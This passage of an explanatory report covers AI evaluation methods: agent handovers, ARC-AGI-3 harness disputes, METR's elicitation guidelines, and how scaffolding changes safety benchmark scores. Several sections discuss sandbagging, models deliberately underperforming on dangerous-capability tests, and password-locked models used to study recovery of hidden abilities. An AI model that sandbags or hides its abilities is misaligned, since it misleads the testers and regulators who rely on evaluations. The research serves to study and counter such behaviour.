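| Answering each submission with "work harder" | In 13 of 15 runs, the agent said it had run out of useful ideas, usually with much of its budget left |
| Refusing to finish until 95% of the budget is gone | The agent used up the budget by retesting old prompts in very large batches |
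| Handing over to a fresh agent with a summary and all the files | Among the highest scores |
| Summarising the conversation every 40,000 tokens | Among the highest scores |

The advice and the handovers together roughly doubled the score at every budget. With a budget of 10,000, the combination helped with each of the five hidden judges. A long instruction to try really hard did not help, and neither did a manager agent that divided the budget among other agents.

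Handovers and summaries also helped when agents were already using nearly all their scored poems. The researchers split a budget of 1,000 scored poems equally among five successive agents. These agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens as agents given only the advice, and made more progress per poem but about the same progress per token. The gain therefore counts as efficiency when measured per poem, but as propensity when measured per token, because the agents worked for longer at about the same rate.

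Similar methods worked in this case and on ARC-AGI-3, although the findings seem to conflict because keeping more of the past raised ARC-AGI-3 scores. Compaction and handovers both replace a long history with a summary, and the fresh agents could still consult their predecessors' files. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded reasoning whether or not it was useful. OpenAI also mentions that models can do slightly worse when their context is nearly full.

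The advice that high scores are possible adds a little knowledge about the task, including the true fact that a good prompt should score about 9, though it contains nothing about what any judge likes. The researchers knew this fact because they had designed the task, but someone trying to speed up a program usually doesn't know how much faster it could run. A useful control would be to give the same advice on a task where no better answer exists, and see how much effort the agent wastes or whether it falsely claims success.

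The experiment is also narrow. Nearly all the results come from Claude Opus 4.6, which was both the agent and the judge, so the agent may have found the judge's tastes unusually easy to guess. The researchers repeated the test of the "high scores are possible" advice with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose score rose from 0.133 to 0.412 on their normalised scale, but they did not report testing the handovers with another model. All the tasks involved poems and a language model's opinion of them. The researchers hope the methods will carry over to other work, but claim only that such changes can have a large effect.

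### For and against a standard setup

ARC Prize says it gives every model the same standard interface so that differences between scores don't reflect how much work each developer put into its setup. It also believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so a test that discards this reasoning measures a version of the model that customers rarely use.

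The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. Both sides have reasonable arguments, though each organisation has a stake in the outcome. OpenAI sells the interface it recommends, but an identical interface may not suit every model equally well.

The standard harness can affect models unevenly. In the November scores, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained 47.7 points with a provider's adapter, from 49.8% to 97.5%, while GPT-6.2 Astra gained 29.7. The leader also changes. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's results list, which omits the harness used for each score, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

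Chance might account for Claude's lead on the standard harness. ARC Prize's semi-private set had 55 games when Claude Opus 4.8 was tested. If the set is still that size and each game scores either 0 or 100, which is the most variable case, the difference between the two models has a margin of error of about 16 points. Comparing the models game by game could narrow that margin. Even on these assumptions, the 30-point effect of the setup on GPT-6.2 Astra is too large to be chance.

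The adapter scores are better evidence of what each model can do with good support, which is what a safety tester usually needs to know. They are now less useful for ranking the best models, because all three are within 3 points of the maximum. The standard harness still separates them by more than 30 points, but its scores partly reflect how well a model takes notes.

Mixing the two kinds of score is harder to defend. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software (the standard harness). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness in July, so the improvement over two months appears to be 92 points if the 99.9% is used, but is 55 points when both models are scored on the standard harness.

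ARC Prize has said it will report both setups on its leaderboard and label them. Readers could then compare models within each setup, but they could not tell which part of the adapter produces the gain. To find out, testers would have to run each model once with only the reasoning kept and once with only compaction.

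## Elicitation effort in safety tests

Developers and governments test whether AI models could help someone build a weapon or break into computers. On ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't measure dangerous abilities, GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points lower with the standard harness than with one that kept its reasoning. If a test of hacking understated a model's ability by that much, a developer might release the model believing it was harmless.

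In these tests, a working attack shows that the model can write one, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with that prompt, those tools and that budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

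Repeating a failed test gives only limited evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails *n* independent tries, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% interval), so 100 failures are compatible with a rate of 3%. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would fail all 100 tries in about nine tests out of ten, but users who made 10,000 tries after its release would succeed about ten times. This calculation accounts only for chance. A better prompt or tool could raise the success rate, and repeating the old prompt wouldn't reveal that.

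Successes can mislead too, because a model may have memorised a solution or benefited from a fault in the scoring. But a tester who wants a reassuring result could explain away any success in this way. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, therefore advises testers to discount a high score only when they have specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a published solution.

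### METR's guidelines

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines are meant to help testers estimate what someone could get out of a model with a moderate amount of further work, without the testers having to do all of that work first. METR chose not to test models exactly as they came because users will try many approaches, a thief could train a stolen model further, and a developer might have adjusted a model so that it fails the particular test.

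The tester begins with basic elicitation, which means training the model to follow instructions and use tools, if it doesn't already, and giving it the best setup available. At a minimum, the model needs room to reason, a command line and some way of managing long tasks. If several versions of the model or setup exist, the tester uses the one that performs best.

The tester then runs the model on development tasks, which are separate from the final test, and sorts its failures by how easily someone could fix them:

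| Kind of failure | Example | On development tasks | On the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a hard technical idea | Try to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it, or decide to patch each case | Leave it, unless the tester had decided to patch such cases |

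Testers can stop elicitation work once no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major kind of failure. They can also stop after fixing the five most important kinds if doing so only brings out new ones.

METR treats a failure caused by missing knowledge as spurious if adding the same text to every prompt, such as today's date or an explanation of the tools, would fix it, and as real if the model needs a hint about a particular task. This distinction is close to the test for whether a prompt is content-neutral.

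Sorting the failures can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 test tasks, and its 60 failures are 15 refusals, 10 tradeoffs and 35 real failures. Its raw score is 40%. The score rises to 55% if the tester counts the refusals as successes, and to 65% if the tester also patches the tradeoffs and the model then succeeds on those tasks. Counting refusals as successes is deliberately generous, since the model might have failed those tasks anyway.

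Next, the tester looks for signs that something went wrong. If a model fails easy tasks, it may have been poorly elicited. If it does much better on the development tasks than on the final test, the setup may fit only the development tasks. The tester would also need to explain scores that vary as widely as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task. If the total falls after the tester excludes or repeats some runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

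Finally, the testers read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and write a report on why. In it, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin, an allowance for abilities that further work might unlock, is large enough. If 50% were the dangerous level and the margin were 10 points, a model would have to score below 40% to pass. METR suggests checking these declarations later by having another team try to beat the score.

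METR called the guidelines informed guesses. When it wrote them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups.

### How large a margin?

To estimate roughly how much further work can raise a model's score, METR (2024) tested a series of agents on 195 tasks in areas such as programming and research. A simple agent built on the raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of them, and the same agent completed 30% with the version that OpenAI had trained further by June 2023. METR then raised the score to 38% by adding better tools and having a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at every step.

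The last gain, of 8 points, was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of 6 points, so the difference has a margin of about 8.5 if we treat the scores as independent. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison would probably have been more precise. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. But METR had tried only some of the known techniques and could not train the model freely.

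One contributor to the forum discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the gap between what models show and what they could do has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. The contributor argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, now brings out most of the abilities that are easy to reach. Messier tasks, whose results are hard to check, may be an exception, the contributor adds. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that unfamiliar games can be another exception.

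Testers can also directly measure how scores rise with effort. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than benchmarks usually allow. The extra tokens added about 12 points on average on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of expert-level questions, but only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The FrontierMath figure comes from just 12 problems. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate what new models can do.

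On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds. However, the definition of "still improving" was easy to meet. With five runs per exercise, a model needed only two more successes out of 355 between 25 and 50 million tokens.

These scores also depend on how the researchers gave credit. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when they didn't. The first figure may be more relevant to hacking, where an attacker can often see whether an attempt worked. In tasks without that feedback, someone would still have to pick the right answer out of many.

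### What testers do in 2026

Later guidance has mostly built on METR's approach. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still refers evaluators who test agents to METR's example protocol. For simpler automated tests, it recommends trying out ideas on two to five items before tuning prompts on a separate set. It also tells evaluators to record whether a model's safeguards were switched on and to report any sign that the model recognised the test. Under its definition, the right level of elicitation depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and isn't always the one that produces the highest possible score.

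Other changes concern who does the testing and what they publish. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose about their tests, and to AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators' independence and access. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and reviews of companies' own risk assessments.

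The UK's AI Security Institute chooses its elicitation effort with particular attackers in mind. These attackers differ in their skill at eliciting abilities, knowledge of the subject and computing budget. A person with a chatbot account may write poor prompts and fail to notice a wrong answer, while a well-funded group could run many copies of a model together. The same model can therefore pose different risks depending on who uses it, and one score can't describe them all. The institute also has its researchers report failed elicitation attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

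Developers don't always explain why their elicitation methods would match what an attacker might do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 50% on how well it justified its elicitation effort. The company had listed prompting, further training and tools among its methods, but had not given this explanation.

Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe one way to give testers an advantage over ordinary users. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. That version was well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign by itself, and the fully trained model refused to try. The refusals show that the safeguards worked in the test, and the helpful-only result is evidence about the model's underlying ability. Anthropic's account of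 the same kind of test for Mythos 5.1 also mentions a helpful-only version.

Removing refusals doesn't guarantee good elicitation. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. But the reviewers say that elicitation may have been poor in one of the automated tests, and that the conclusion depends too much on the judgement of a few experts.

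### When elicitation can bound a risk

To make a safety decision, a developer needs an upper limit on what a model might do, but a test score alone gives only a lower limit. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the conditions under which a score can serve as an upper limit. These conditions depend on whether the danger comes from people misusing the model or from the model itself.

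In the first case, a team of testers stands in for the attackers. If the testers are at least as skilled and have at least as much time and computing power, the attackers should not do much better than they do. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The comparison holds only for methods known at the time, so the developer has to repeat the test as methods improve. Retesting works while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond, but nobody can recall a model that anyone can download.

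In the second case, a model may do worse in the test than it would in use. It may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, or it may imitate how a person would do the task when it has a better method of its own. Redwood Research considers prompting a helpful-only model sufficient if ordinary helpfulness training has removed the common causes of poor performance and the developer has good reason to think that the remaining causes, especially sandbagging limited to a few important tasks, are unlikely.

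The author thought that models at the time were not capable of such targeted sandbagging. Models have improved a great deal since, so a developer would need new evidence to make that claim now. The developer could check whether a model's scores fit the trend of earlier models, or whether it fails tasks easier than others it completes. Neither check helps much if nobody knows how to predict the ability being tested.

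If a developer can't rule out sandbagging, prompting is not enough and the model needs further training on the dangerous task itself. For this training to reveal the ability, three things must be true:

- A model that would underperform in the test also underperforms on the training tasks. With ten dangerous tasks split into five for training and five for testing, a model might hold back on only one, and that one might be in the test.
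- The training penalises underperformance. It may not if human graders can't tell a model's best work from its second best, or if human demonstrations teach it a method worse than its own.
- The training actually changes the behaviour. Redwood Research expects this to take few examples when a model is merely holding back, but abilities that did not come from training may be harder to bring out that way.

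Researchers can test this reasoning on models whose hidden ability they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. If a hypothetical model scores 80% with the password and 10% without, a method that reaches 45% has recovered half of what was hidden. With an ordinary model, a tester would see only the 45% and would not know how much was missing.

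*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) used a password-locked model and a second one trained further in a way meant to make its ability harder to recover. Starting the model's reply for it, which takes no training or solved examples, brought back part of the hidden ability. The same technique raised Claude 2.1's score from 27% to 98% in Anthropic's test with the hidden sentence. A model that fails with a plain prompt may therefore still have the ability, and because the recovery was only partial, so may a model that fails with a prefilled reply.

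Such experiments can show that an elicitation method is too weak, but not that it is strong enough for ordinary models. Researchers built the locked models to fail, and abilities hidden for other reasons may be easier or harder to recover. The results depend on how well they locked the model. Researchers also cannot build a test around an ability that no one has yet elicited.

### Safety scores also depend on the setup

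Other safety tests measure how a model behaves, for example whether it gives biased answers or flatters the user. In these tests, a single bad answer shows that the model can misbehave, but a good score doesn't show that it will behave well in a different setup. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four such benchmarks, asking the questions directly and through three setups. One setup gave the model simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer. Each of these two lowered the combined safety score by only 0.8 points.

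The third setup, called map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. The model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call that includes the original question. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also helped build the test software. Excluding its results, the drop is still 5.6 points.

Longer reasoning does not explain the loss. On a set of 200 questions, a prompt that added only a request for a chain of thought changed five models' scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. Splitting the same questions lowered their scores by 5.5 to 30.0 points. DeepSeek V3.2 had the worst result in both cases. The figures don't measure safety alone, because a quarter of the questions tested facts about AI.

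Part of the explanation is that most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice and splitting a question usually removed the answer options. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had options before splitting. At any given position in the split, at most five of the smaller questions included them. If the options include "the passage does not say", a call made without them may look for a definite answer, and the final call then has to choose based on that work.

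Gringras tested this by restoring the answer options in every model call. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.

| Model | Right out of 200, asked directly | Question split | Split, options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
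| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from removing the options from the question. However, the restored version also told the model in each call to consider the options, and this instruction may have helped by itself. GPT-5.2's improvement could also be due to chance, and Llama 4 Maverick's loss must have another cause.

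The combined score also hides large differences between models. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user, splitting lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8, while the average across models rose by only 0.4.

The setup with a critic shows the same kind of response bias as the car wash prompts. Some BBQ passages don't contain the answer, and the right response is to say so. The critic raised accuracy on these passages from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that do contain the answer. On a benchmark with only the unanswerable passages, the critic would have looked like a small gain in safety. In another experiment, Gringras put BBQ questions through a chain of four calls with a strong instruction to look for bias. When the passage gave the answer, models still said it was unknown 31.6% of the time, compared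 with 9.4% when asked directly. The instruction probably mattered more than the extra calls, because four calls with only a minimal instruction changed each model's overall BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points.
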